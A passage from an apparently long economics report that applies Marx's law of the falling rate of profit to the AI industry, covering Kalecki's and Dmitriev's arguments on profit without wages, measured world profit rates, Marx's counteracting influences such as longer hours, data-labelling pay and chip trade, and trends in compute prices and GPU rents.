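Demand for human services may not grow that fast. A reader of Milanović's essay commented that people value human performance partly because they grew up when all performance was human. Children who grow up with AI music and writing may not share this preference, so the human sector could shrink with each generation.

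Milanović thinks mainstream economics leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that without wages, it isn't clear who would buy the products, and profits would disappear for lack of customers.

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki's account of profits offers a reply. Villarreal sets out the equations. Everything that a closed economy without a government produces is either consumption or investment, and all the income from it is either wages or profit. If workers spend all their wages, these cancel out, and

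gross profit = gross investment + capitalists' consumption

This equation holds even if no one earns wages. If the owners of a fully automated economy spend 150 a year on replacing machines and 100 on their own consumption, they receive 250 in gross profit and 100 in net profit, because they buy from one another.

Kalecki's equation shows that profit without wages is possible, but not that owners would spend enough to bring it about. If a bakery's customers lose their jobs, the bakery will probably cancel its order for new ovens, which reduces the oven maker's profit too. Milanović's worry may therefore be justified during the transition, even if a fully automated economy could work once established. In the fuller version of Kalecki's equation, a budget deficit adds to profits, so the government could replace some of the lost demand by borrowing money to pay people without jobs.

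Kalecki's argument concerns demand. The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev had already challenged the link between labour and profit by analysing production, in an 1898 essay on David Ricardo's theory of value. He imagined an economy in which machines make everything, including other machines, and showed that there could still be a profit.

The machines-and-bread economy gives the same result without its workers. Machine makers turn 80 machines into 120, so they earn 50% whatever a machine costs. Bakers turn 40 machines into 100 loaves, and they also earn 50% if the loaves sell for the price of 60 machines. Bowles's price equation gives the same answer when the labour input is zero. Profit comes from machine makers producing more machines than they use up.

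A Marxist who follows Kliman's method would dispute the price of those 120 machines. Without any labour to add new value, they are together worth only what the original 80 were worth. Each machine's price therefore falls by a third, and the rate of profit is 1.5 × ⅔ − 1 = 0, even though the owners have 50% more machines, just as they do in Dmitriev's account.

I think Dmitriev's measure is more useful for predicting what would happen to the owners, because they could consume the extra output or use it to expand. But their 50% rate of profit might not last. If electricity or good sites for machines ran short, the people who owned them could charge more, and part of the surplus would become rent instead of profit.

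### What has happened to the rate of profit so far?

The rate of profit seems to have fallen slowly since 1960, mostly before 1980. *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019* (Basu, Huato and colleagues, 2021) divides the world's profits by its stock of fixed capital, such as buildings and machines. This rate was about 14–15% in the early 1960s and about 12% in the early 1980s. It then recovered for a few years before drifting down slightly. *Was Marx Right* (Rotta and Kumar, 2023) also finds that the average rate across 43 countries fell from 2000 to 2014, while capital intensity rose.

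Basu and colleagues split the rate of profit into two parts:

profit ÷ capital = (profit ÷ output) × (output ÷ capital)

From 1960 to 2019, profit's share of output grew by about 0.4% a year, which on its own would have raised the rate of profit. But output per unit of capital fell by about 0.6% a year, so the rate fell. This is close to what Marx described, with owners taking a larger share of income but needing ever more capital to earn it.

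The size of the fall depends on which countries are in the sample. Basu and colleagues find that the rate fell by an average of 0.25% a year when they use every country with data in a given year, and by 0.52% a year when they use the same 25 countries throughout. Over the whole period, the rate fell by about a seventh on the first measure and about a quarter on the second. Most of the 25 are rich countries, and China isn't among them.

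The choice of dates also matters. López-Espejo (2025), in *La ley del descenso tendencial de la tasa de ganancia*, estimates the rate of profit in Spain from 1960 to 2024 and concludes that the results confirm Marx's law.

| Spain | *k* | *e* | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 6.84 | 107% | 13.6% |
| 1974 | 4.38 | 87% | 16.3% |
| 2013 | 7.76 | 84% | 9.6% |
| 2024 | 6.63 | 75% | 9.8% |

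Between 1974 and 2013, the rate of profit fell almost entirely because *k* rose, as Marx predicted. But *k* was slightly lower in 2024 than in 1960, so the whole fall between those years came from a lower rate of surplus value. López-Espejo relies on trend lines fitted to all the years, which show *k* rising, so the same data could support either explanation.

The definition of capital makes an even bigger difference. Villarreal estimates an American rate of profit of about 50% in 1929 and 26% in 1980, with a slight recovery since. These figures are far above those for the world as a whole, partly because he counts only a year's depreciation and wages as capital, not the full stock of equipment. For the AI developer with 400 chips described earlier, that choice alone raised the rate from 20% to 50%.

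Links also objects to the capital stock figures, arguing that national accounts value American companies' fixed capital at five to seven times the book value in their tax returns, which turns a rise in profits into a falling rate of profit. Tax records aren't neutral either, because American tax law often lets companies write off equipment long before it wears out. A fully written-off chip counts as no capital in those records, even if it is still earning rent.

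Barkai and Benzell instead measure profit as a share of the value that American businesses add, after subtracting the cost of capital, including a normal return to investors. This share fell from 1946 to the early 1980s and has risen since, although it is still below its level in the decade after the Second World War. It can rise while the rate of profit on capital falls, because it leaves out the ordinary return that makes up much of profit in Marx's sense. International Viewpoint's *Global profits an upward turn* reports that American profits have grown faster in the 2020s than in the 1980s, but capital has grown as well, so faster profit growth doesn't show that the rate is rising.

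An AI boom could push the measured rate up before pushing it down. Suppose the world has capital of 100 that earns 12, and companies spend another 5 on AI data centres. If Nvidia's profit is about 42% of that cost, as for the one-gigawatt data centre described earlier, Nvidia earns 2.1 straight away. The general rate that year is 14.1/105, or 13.4%, even if the data centres have earned nothing yet. If building then stops and the data centres still earn nothing, the rate drops to 12/105, or 11.4%. Total profits would have to rise by 5%, to 12.6, to bring the rate back to 12%.

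## What are Marx's counteracting influences, and which operate in AI?

Marx listed six influences that slow or reverse the fall in the rate of profit. Leaving aside cheaper equipment, two already operate in AI, foreign trade and investors' acceptance of low returns. People who use AI also seem to work longer and harder, though nobody has shown that this adds much to profit. There is too little evidence to judge whether low wages and displaced workers also counteract the fall.

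The list comes from chapter 14 of the third volume, in *Capital Vol. III Part III*. Industry had accumulated so much machinery by Marx's day that he thought economists should ask why the rate of profit hadn't fallen faster. He gave these reasons, in this order:

1. **More intense exploitation.** Longer hours and harder work raise *e*, the rate of surplus value.
2. **Wages below the value of labour power.** Employers who pay less than it costs to keep a worker also raise *e*.
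3. **Cheaper elements of constant capital.** Falling prices for machines and materials hold down *k*, the ratio of constant to variable capital. For AI this mostly means the price of compute, which the next section covers.
4. **Relative overpopulation.** Unemployed workers make labour cheap, so some industries use a lot of it, which lowers the average *k* and raises the average *e*.
5. **Foreign trade.** Imported equipment lowers *k*, and imported food and clothing raise *e* by making workers cheaper to support.
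6. **The growth of share capital.** Some investors accept a low return, which changes neither *e* nor *k* but leaves more profit for everyone else.

Marx thought several of these influences have the same cause as the fall in the rate of profit. A machine that replaces workers raises *k*, but it also puts people out of work and raises the surplus from those who remain. Rising productivity gives each worker more equipment, but it also makes that equipment cheaper. He therefore expected the influences to slow the fall without stopping it.

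### Longer hours and harder work

A longer working day is the simplest case, because it needs little extra machinery. Suppose a worker on a 40-hour week covers their wages in the first 20 hours. If they work 72 hours for the same pay, *e* rises from 100% to 260%. With *k* at 4, the rate of profit goes from 20% to 52%.

Making one worker operate more machines is different because it also raises *k*. Marx imagines a worker who replaces three others and produces as much surplus as two of them did. The table adds figures to his example, using a capital of 600.

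| | *c* | *v* | *s* | *e* | *k* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three workers | 300 | 300 | 300 | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| One worker, with twice the surplus | 500 | 100 | 200 | 200% | 5 | 33⅓% |
| One worker, with the old surplus | 500 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 5 | 16⅔% |

The rate of profit falls even though *e* doubles, but it would have fallen much further if *e* had stayed the same.

Researchers who direct AI agents are like the worker with more machines. In *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) uses OpenAI data to estimate that agents run by OpenAI's researchers do 3.1 days of work for every eight-hour shift, using up to $2.5 million of inference a year. If a researcher earns $1 million and already uses $3 million of compute, adding $2.5 million raises *k* from 3 to 5.5. The surplus per researcher must then rise by about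 63% to keep the rate of profit unchanged.

It's unclear how much more these workers produce. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming each line of code is as good as it used to be. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

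Code output has since become a much worse measure. Anthropic's code per engineer had risen eightfold since 2024, and by the third quarter of 2026 the rise was more than 45-fold, according to *Anthropic招股书里的秘密* (梁卡尔, 2026). Yet Mowshowitz finds that the company's revenue growth slowed that quarter. If each line of code had kept its value, a fivefold jump in output in three months should have shown up elsewhere in the business.

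Revenue per employee is no better a measure of exploitation. Anthropic's reached $6.6 million in the year to September 2026, which 梁卡尔 puts at nearly three times Apple's and six times Microsoft's. Epoch AI gives $5.1 million for Nvidia in its last full financial year. But Nvidia made a very large profit and Anthropic made a small loss, so high revenue per employee doesn't mean a high surplus.

The evidence on working hours is a little better. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) describes an analysis of 9,140 office workers by ActivTrak, which sells staff-monitoring software. AI users' working days spanned up to 90 minutes more than other people's. That may overstate the effect, since a longer span can include longer breaks, and busy people may be more likely to start using AI.

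A study from the University of California, Berkeley, shows how AI might cause the extra work. Over eight months, the researchers interviewed 40 people in engineering, design, operations and other roles. They found that AI made new tasks easy to start, so employees took on more of them and filled their breaks with prompting, even when nobody had told them to use the tools (Fortune, February 2026). The researchers write that AI tools "consistently intensified" work (extract reprinted in beSpacific's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work*, 2026). This is close to what Marx meant by intensity, though some of the pressure came from the workers themselves.

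Some AI start-ups have openly lengthened the working week. Nolan (2025), in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China’s outlawed ‘996’…*, reported that some expected 12-hour days, six days a week, the 72 hours in the example above. The practice isn't universal, even in China. The founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, told an audience that his staff do no overtime, according to Royle (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't do overtime*.

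Long hours raise *e* only if the extra hours go unpaid, and many start-up employees expect a large reward. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, gives the example of someone who works 80-hour weeks for up to three years and leaves with $10 million, which is about $800 an hour over three full years. But most start-ups fail, and an employee whose shares end up worthless will have worked those hours for an ordinary salary or less.

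The first of Marx's counteracting influences is probably present, more clearly among ordinary office workers than at the leading developers. Its effect on profit isn't yet measurable. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly 90% of executives saw no effect of AI on labour productivity.

Marx also argued under this heading that the temporary surplus profits of firms that adopt an invention early check the fall in the rate of profit. Nvidia's profits would qualify as long as its lead lasts.

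### Wages below the value of labour power

Marx gave wage cuts only two sentences because he thought they belonged in a study of competition that he hadn't written, but he called them one of the most important counteracting influences. If a business has a capital of 400*c* + 100*v* and a surplus of 100, its rate of profit is 20%. If it cuts wages by a tenth and its workers produce as much as before, *v* falls to 90, the surplus rises to 110 and the rate of profit rises to 22.4%.

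Frontier developers do the opposite, as Anthropic's average pay of more than $1 million a year shows.

Data labelling, in which people write, sort and grade the examples that models learn from, is the most likely place to find very low pay. The journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, charged OpenAI $12.50 an hour. But low pay isn't always below the value of labour power, which for Marx depends on what workers in a particular place need and expect. The legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time, so some labellers earned less and others more.

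Data labelling has also changed since then. Mercor, an American company, recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write and grade answers, and in 2025 it paid some of them more than $100 an hour. An industry-wide average would not show either extreme of pay.

Because OpenAI's payments to Sama count as constant capital, cheap labelling lowers *k* at OpenAI and raises *e* at Sama.

Pay in the office jobs that AI can partly do hasn't clearly fallen. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that the effects on young workers appeared much more in employment than in pay, possibly because employers find it easier to stop hiring than to cut salaries. If so, pay could fall later. Even then, a programmer whose salary fell by 20% would probably still earn more than the cost of living and training. The influence is therefore absent at AI developers, plausible in parts of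 data labelling, and not yet measurable in the office jobs exposed to AI.

### Displaced workers in labour-intensive services

According to Marx, mechanised industries release workers, who can then be hired at low wages. As a result, some trades keep using manual labour for longer than they otherwise would, and new industries emerge, especially in luxuries, that employ many people with little equipment. Both have unusually high rates of profit, which raise the general rate.

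Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each earn 1 and produce a surplus of 1. AI then replaces 20 of them and adds 40 to constant capital.

| | *c* | *v* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| The 20 workers stay unemployed | 440 | 80 | 80 | 15.4% |
| They move into services at 20% lower pay | 450 | 96 | 104 | 19.0% |

The new service jobs recover most of the lost profitability because they need very little equipment, here 10 for all 20 workers, and the employers keep what they save on wages.

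The first step, in which AI puts large numbers of people out of work, is hard to see so far. In the survey Tangermann reported, more than 90% of executives said AI had had no impact on employment. But executives may not notice jobs they would have created without AI, and the losses among young workers may be jobs that were never created.

The second step is even harder to trace. If someone who would have become a programmer takes a job in a care home instead, no record shows a move between industries, because they never worked as a programmer. Researchers would have to follow graduates in exposed subjects for several years and compare their jobs and pay with those of earlier classes.

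Cheap labour could also slow the adoption of AI. If an hour's work by an AI agent costs $15, a company will use it to replace someone who costs $20 an hour but not someone who costs $12. A fall in pay could therefore keep companies from replacing some workers, as Marx described.

Data labelling is the closest thing in AI to one of Marx's new industries. It started with a lot of labour and little equipment. Marx expected such industries to mechanise gradually like the rest, and developers already use models to grade other models' answers. But data labelling is too small to have much effect on the general rate of profit, and nobody has shown that its workers came from jobs that AI took over.

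### Imported chips, export controls and overseas work

Foreign trade clearly lowers *k* for American developers, who depend on chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Buying from the most efficient factories costs less than building equally good ones at home. The developers don't get the whole benefit, because TSMC and the memory makers can charge well above their costs.

Marx had an explanation for such profits too. A country with more advanced methods can sell its goods abroad for more than their value and still undercut local producers, just as the first firm to use an invention does at home. Owners in the more advanced country receive more labour than they give in exchange. American companies that sell chips and AI models abroad fit this description, and so does TSMC.

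Export controls work the other way. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules, then took a charge of $4.5 billion in the quarter to April 2025 after the government required a licence for that as well. For Chinese developers, the controls mean dearer chips or worse ones. If the developer with $4 million of chips, $1 million of wages and $1 million of surplus had to pay 25% more for the same chips, its rate of profit would drop from 20% to 16⅔%. (A tariff on imported chips would have the same effect on an American company.)

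Goodell Ugalde connects trade barriers to the AI boom. He starts from the Polish-German Marxist Rosa Luxemburg, who argued that owners can't sell everything their workers produce unless they find buyers outside the capitalist economy. He argues that investors used to send spare capital abroad, but tariffs have made this harder, so more of it has gone into AI. That could explain why money stayed in rich countries, but not why investors chose AI over housing or shipyards. The AI industry also depends on a rapidly growing trade in chips.

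Overseas data work resembles the colonial investments that Marx thought could earn higher profits because of "the use of slaves, coolies, etc." Sama's workers were employees, not slaves, and the gap between $12.50 and $2 isn't all profit, since Sama also paid for managers, offices and taxes. But the work went to Nairobi largely because wages there are low, which is the mechanism Marx had in mind.

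Foreign trade therefore operates in AI, though its net effect is uncertain. Marx warned that trade also lets businesses expand, which speeds up accumulation and eventually raises *k*. Cheap imported chips have done this. They lower the cost of each unit of compute, but also make it possible to build data centres on the present scale.

### Debt, leases and shares

Marx's last influence depends on businesses whose whole return, including any interest they pay, is low, as he thought the railways' was. He says borrowing alone makes no difference to the general rate of profit, because he counts both the lender's interest and what the business keeps as profit.

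In Marx's example, five industries share a surplus of 110 on a capital of 500, so each earns 22%. If investors in the 95*c* + 5*v* industry accept a return of only 5, the other four share the remaining 105 on a capital of 400 and earn 26.25%.

The financing vehicle that leases Google's chips to Anthropic is a good match. If US Treasury bonds yield about 4%, its $34.5 billion of debt costs about 6% a year on average. Debt pays for nearly all the chips, so unless the rent greatly exceeds what the lenders are due, the chips as a whole earn roughly 6%, about half the world average of about 12%. At 12%, their owners would receive about $2 billion more a year.

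CoreWeave's 2% return in 2024 was lower still, but its investors didn't set out to earn 2%.

The same doubt applies to developers' shares. The prospectus in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares, of which the company itself was selling 97%, so nearly all the money was new capital. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. Treating all of that as profit gives about 5.5% a year on the $141 billion it had raised before the listing, or somewhat more if part of the money arrived late in the period. That is also below the general rate, but people who paid $83 a share were hoping for much more, whereas Marx's railway investors had settled for a low return.

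This influence is therefore present in some leases, but we can't yet tell whether it is present in shares. It also wouldn't appear in most statistics. Basu and colleagues divide all profits by all fixed capital, so their average already includes investments with low returns. Marx was describing the rate that other capitalists see, which he thought was higher than the true average.

Timcke and Goodell Ugalde give finance a different role, in which credit postpones a crisis by funding investment that present profits wouldn't justify. Goodell Ugalde calls his outlets for surplus counter-tendencies to the falling rate of profit, but they explain how owners find a use for their capital, not why some would accept a low return. The two accounts of finance could both be true.

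### Can the law be tested?

Marx's six counteracting influences make it hard to say what would count as evidence against his law, because a fall in the rate of profit supports the law and a rise can be attributed to these influences. The law therefore implies only that AI will lower the rate of profit unless something prevents it.

Heinrich makes a version of this charge. MR Online's *A Critique of Heinrich’s, ‘Crisis Theory’*, which defends Marx, summarises Heinrich as arguing that the law is indeterminate and that no measure could verify it. A reply in Monthly Review (2014) traces his theoretical points to the economist Joan Robinson's *An Essay on Marxian Economics* (1942).

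Marxists can't easily avoid the problem by treating the law as a minor part of the theory. Links' *Marx was wrong about the declining rate of profit* points out that Marx called the law "in every respect the most important law of modern political economy" in his notebooks of the late 1850s.

Kliman and colleagues defend the law by arguing that it is meant to explain rather than predict, which fits the way Marx began. According to *Chapter 13*, an online commentary on *Capital*, earlier economists had already observed that the rate of profit tended to fall, and Marx was looking for the reason.

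The tendency is also useful for identifying what would keep the rate of profit from falling. Since *r* = *e*/(1 + *k*), the rate of profit holds steady only if *e* grows in the same proportion as 1 + *k*. If AI doubles *k* from 4 to 8, *e* must rise from 100% to 180% to keep the rate of profit at 20%. The six influences are then a checklist, which includes whether hours have lengthened, wages have fallen and chips have become cheaper.

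That is a useful defence, but a weaker one than it seems. The condition follows from the definition of the rate of profit, and would be just as true if Marx had predicted a rising rate. Other forces can counteract gravity too, but physicists can still test it because they can measure air resistance and buoyancy separately and calculate how fast an object should fall. But Marx didn't give the size of any of his influences, and he wrote that the law's effects become pronounced only in certain circumstances and over long periods.

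For a fair test, an economist would have to estimate in advance how much each influence, such as longer hours, lower wages or cheaper chips, should add to the rate of profit over, say, the next ten years, and then compare the total with what happens. If *k* rose sharply and the influences were as weak as expected, but the rate of profit still didn't fall, that would be strong evidence against Marx.

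## Have compute prices fallen, and has that offset the growth in spending?

Some compute prices have fallen, but not by enough to offset the growth in spending. New AI chips cost less and less per unit of computing power, and the cost of getting a given quality of answer from an AI model has fallen sharply. But the hourly rent on existing chips rose during 2026, and the largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year.

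Cheaper means of production are the third of Marx's counteracting influences. He expected that they would usually only slow the growth of constant capital, but in *Capital Vol. III Part III* he allowed that its total value might stay the same or even fall in isolated cases. Whether AI is one of those cases depends on total spending, which people often confuse with three different prices.

| Measure | Whose costs it affects most directly | Recent change |
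|---|---|---|
| Price of computing power in new chips | Companies that buy chips | Down by roughly a quarter to a third a year |
| Hourly rent of a given chip | Developers that rent chips | Up about 30% in early 2026 |
| Price of AI output at a fixed level of capability | Businesses that use AI | Down about 13-fold a year |
| Total spending on equipment | Everyone in the chain | Up about 70% a year at the largest cloud companies |

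### What a dollar of new chips buys

Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has historically bought about 30% more computing power each year, so the price per unit has fallen by about 23% a year.

Spending and sales figures suggest a somewhat faster fall. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If spending grew 1.7-fold a year, the price per unit of computing power fell 32% a year (1.7/2.5 = 0.68).

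That calculation is rough, because the cloud companies' capital spending also covers buildings, power equipment and Amazon's warehouses, and other companies buy AI chips too. If chips took a growing share of the total, spending on them grew faster than 70% and their price fell less than 32%. The price probably fell by between a quarter and a third a year.

Raw computing power also understates what newer chips can do. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measures how much work the world's chips could do for AI agents, which read long documents and take many steps. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. New chips got cheaper much faster per unit of agents' work than per unit of raw computing power.

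### Rents on chips already in use

The H100, which Nvidia released in September 2022, has the longest record of rental prices. Eugene Cheah's essay *$2 H100s* (2024) describes the first part of that record, from about $8 an hour when the chip was scarce to less than $2 on several marketplaces by October 2024.

Rents then began to rise. Epoch AI put the increase in 2026 at about 30% by May. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, recorded $3.28 an hour for the H100 on September 7, up 22% from $2.69 a month earlier. The article attributes the rise to companies turning to older chips because they couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newest ones. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the prices of those two chips moved in opposite directions in late November.

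| Nvidia chip | September 7 (Ornn), $ per hour | November 28 (EconoTimes), $ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.28 | 2.95 |
| H200 (an H100 with more memory) | 4.56 | 6.88 |
| B200 (next generation) | 6.75 | 9.52 |
| B300 (a later version of the B200) | – | 10.85 |

The table's two columns show the H100's price falling 10% in under three months while the H200's rose 51%. Some of that change may not be real, because EconoTimes doesn't name its data provider and the two columns may come from different methods.

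EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures of the H100's rental price from a single week in October. The first, which uses completed rentals, gives more weight to large ones and adjusts for extreme prices, was $2.74 an hour. The second, the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers, was $3.53, or 29% more.

An advertised price is what a provider asks of customers without a contract. Large customers negotiate, so an index that gives them more weight will tend to be lower. Neither measure captures the multi-year contracts under which Anthropic rents most of its compute. Ornn's H100 price also moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within 30 days, so a comparison could show a rise or a fall depending on the dates chosen.

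Another problem is that the newer chips cost more to rent than the H100 per unit of raw computing power. In late November, the H200 cost 2.3 times as much to rent as the H100, though it has the same raw computing power. The B200 cost 3.2 times as much as the H100 and has about two and a half times its computing power. Renters were evidently paying for memory, which the H200 has more of and can read about 1.4 times as fast.

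Marx's theory allows chip rents to rise while production gets cheaper. *Capital III, Chapter 14* (2015), an online commentary on Marx's chapter about counteracting influences, distinguishes a change in the value of constant capital from a change in its price caused by supply and demand. In a boom, demand can push the price of materials above their price of production and keep it there for some time, partly because producers have to invest heavily before they can supply more. On this view, the rents of 2026 are a temporary gain for chip owners and don't mean that chips have become harder to make. Developers still have to pay these rents, so their constant capital rises in money terms.

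### The price of a fixed level of capability

The price of getting AI to do work of a given standard has fallen fastest. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

One of their examples is a 75% score on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

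The fall in prices varies with the task and slows with time. Prices fell 50–52% a quarter for mathematics and 39–43% for games. The price of reaching a given score fell 66% a quarter when the score was new and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors match it, which resembles Marx's account of an innovator's surplus profit.

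*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year, using a different set of prices and tests. It attributes the fall to hardware, better algorithms and economic forces such as competition.

Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall. If hardware makes computing 1.3 to 1.5 times cheaper a year, the other sources must contribute a factor of about 9 to 10 to reach the total factor of 13. Hardware accounts for 10% to 15% of the fall on a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because these factors multiply.

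Readers of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investor subsidies account for part of the fall in prices. Subsidies can't explain much of it. A developer that went from covering its costs to charging half of them would halve its price once, whereas Roodman and Bye describe a 13-fold fall each year for five years.

The other reader pointed out that finished work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve it, and expected their price to fall much more slowly. This is the stronger objection. If a $10 task consists of $5 of AI and $5 of human checking, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI cuts the total only to $5.38, and further falls can save at most another 38 cents.

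### How fast prices would have to fall

Marx saw that the number of machines alone doesn't determine what happens to profit. *Theories of Surplus Value, Part III, Chapter 23* (2019), an online commentary on his notebooks, quotes him writing that the decline in the rate of profit is "not simply a question of the quantitative ratio but of the value ratio".

The equation from the start of the report expresses this:

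*k* = (*p*/*w*) × (*M*/*L*)

The growth of *k* is the growth of physical equipment per worker (*M*/*L*), plus the change in its unit price (*p*), less the growth of wages per worker (*w*). Adding percentages like this works only when the changes are small. For changes as large as those in AI, it is safer to multiply:

change in *k* = (change in *M*/*L* × change in *p*) ÷ change in *w*

where each change is a ratio, such as 1.7 for a rise of 70%.

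If employment and wages stay constant and the compute that companies buy grows 2.5-fold in a year, *p* must fall to 1/2.5, or 40%, of its earlier level for *k* to hold steady. That is a 60% fall in price, about twice the annual fall that capital spending implies.

The table starts with a *k* of 4 and a rate of surplus value of 100%, and treats all constant capital as compute.

| Change in the price of a unit of compute | *k* after one year | Rate of profit | Rate of surplus value needed to keep the rate of profit at 20% |
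|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 60% | 4.0 | 20% | 100% |
| Falls 32% (implied by capital spending) | 6.8 | 12.8% | 156% |
| Falls 23% (Epoch AI's long-run estimate) | 7.7 | 11.5% | 174% |
| No change | 10.0 | 9.1% | 220% |
| Rises 30% (as rents did in early 2026) | 13.0 | 7.1% | 280% |

Cheaper chips have therefore slowed the rise in *k* without stopping it. In the second row, *k* is 6.8, but it would have reached 10 if chip prices had not fallen.

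Choosing a different unit of compute doesn't change this result. If chips' capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold while spending grew 1.7-fold, the price of that work fell by 63%, but it would have had to fall by 78% to hold *k* steady. Price times quantity always equals total spending, so *k* rises 1.7-fold whichever unit is used. The unit matters only for the organic composition in Marx's strict sense, which follows the physical quantity.

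Employment and wages at the developers aren't constant. OpenAI expected to triple its compute spending in 2026, and its staff have been doubling each year. If its staff doubled again and pay per person didn't change, its *k* would rise by half. If pay per person also rose by half, *k* would stay the same. A company can hold *k* down by paying its researchers more, but that doesn't raise its profits.

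The table also exaggerates the effect on the whole economy. Most constant capital has nothing to do with AI, so a fall in the profit rate that would ruin an AI company barely changes the general rate at first. Suppose an economy has constant capital of 400, of which 10 is compute, and variable capital and surplus value of 100 each. If compute grows 70% a year and nothing else changes, the general rate of profit falls from 20% to 19.7% after one year and 18.5% after three.

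### Who keeps the savings

Cheaper production lowers a buyer's constant capital only if the seller passes the saving on. Suppose a chip costs $8,000 to make and sells for $32,000, and a better process halves the cost of making it. If rivals can copy the process, competition will force the price down. A seller without close rivals can go on charging $32,000 and make another $4,000 on each chip. In Marx's terms, the chip's value has then fallen, but the AI developer buying it spends as much constant capital as before.

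Nvidia seems to have passed most of its recent cost savings on to customers, though its prices were already far above its direct costs. Its gross margin has risen slightly since early 2025, which means its prices went from about 3.7 to 4.0 times those costs. If the direct cost of a unit of computing power halved over that time, the price fell by 46%. Nvidia's market power explains why compute is expensive, but not why its price falls more slowly than spending rises.

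Landlords stand between the chip and the developer, and their rents follow a different rule. Bontadini and colleagues use the standard economic formula for the rent that a competitive owner would charge:

yearly rent = price of the asset × (required return + wear + yearly fall in the price of new assets)

All three rates are adjusted for inflation. The last term is included because an owner loses money when new equipment gets cheaper and must recover that loss from tenants. (The preliminary draft subtracts this term in its main equation, but the derivation in its footnote implies adding it.)

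Suppose the owner of a $30,000 chip requires a 10% return and loses 10% of its chips to failures each year. If new chips of the same power get 25% cheaper each year, the rent is $13,500 a year, or $1.54 an hour, excluding electricity, buildings and staff. If their price were steady, the rent would be only $0.68 an hour. Faster progress in chips therefore makes next year's compute cheaper but raises this year's rent for a chip of a given price.

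Bontadini and colleagues want to measure the rental price of AI as a whole, including chips, software and data, because most businesses buy finished AI services instead of owning equipment. They divide the price customers pay by an index of what the model can do. If a subscription stays at $20 a month while the model's capability index rises by half, the quality-adjusted price falls by a third, though official price statistics may record no change. They treat a fall in this price as an early sign that AI will spread through the economy. On its own, their trial index suggests AI will spread widely, but their estimates of how firms respond to prices are more mixed.

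### Using chips more fully

Chapter 5 of the third volume of *Capital*, in the Marxists Internet Archive's text, is about what Marx called economy in the employment of constant capital. A business can get more from its equipment without the equipment becoming cheaper. Much of what AI engineers call efficiency is economy of this kind.

One of his examples is the engine that drives a factory. An engine with twice the horsepower doesn't cost twice as much, so a larger engine shared by more workers costs less per worker. Running an AI model also involves work that users can share. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. Each time the rack adds to its answers, it has to read about 500 gigabytes of model data from memory, whether it is serving one user or hundreds. By Epoch AI's formula, the rack can produce at most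 about 109,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second with 100 simultaneous users, and 667,000 with 870. Real systems produce fewer, but they still gain from sharing.

Operators also use parts of the chips that would otherwise sit idle. Reading a user's request mainly strains the chips' processors, while writing the answer mainly strains the connection to their memory. An operator can therefore start reading the next requests while the rack is still writing. Another method uses a small model to guess the next few words and the large model to check them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this raises a rack's total output 1.6- to 2-fold.

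The oldest method is to run the equipment for longer. Marx calculated that a factory working 18 hours a day instead of 12 recovers the value of its machines in two thirds of the time. Suppose a chip costs its owner $8,000 a year whether or not anyone uses it. If it is used half the time, each hour of use costs $1.83, and if it is used 80% of the time, $1.14. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars*, Anthropic schedules training around customers' busiest hours to reduce its costs, which lets the same chips serve programmers during the day and train models at night.

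Unlike a price cut, these efficiency gains can lower the organic composition, because a developer that needs fewer chips for the same work has fewer chips per worker.

Cheaper compute lowers a developer's total spending only if the developer doesn't expand its use enough to offset the savings. A company that doubles the output of its chips can halve its compute bill or serve twice as many customers for the same money, and AI developers have consistently chosen to expand. Marx expected this, writing that cheaper means of production don't rule out an increase in "their absolute aggregate value", because businesses use so many more of them.

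### Losses on old chips

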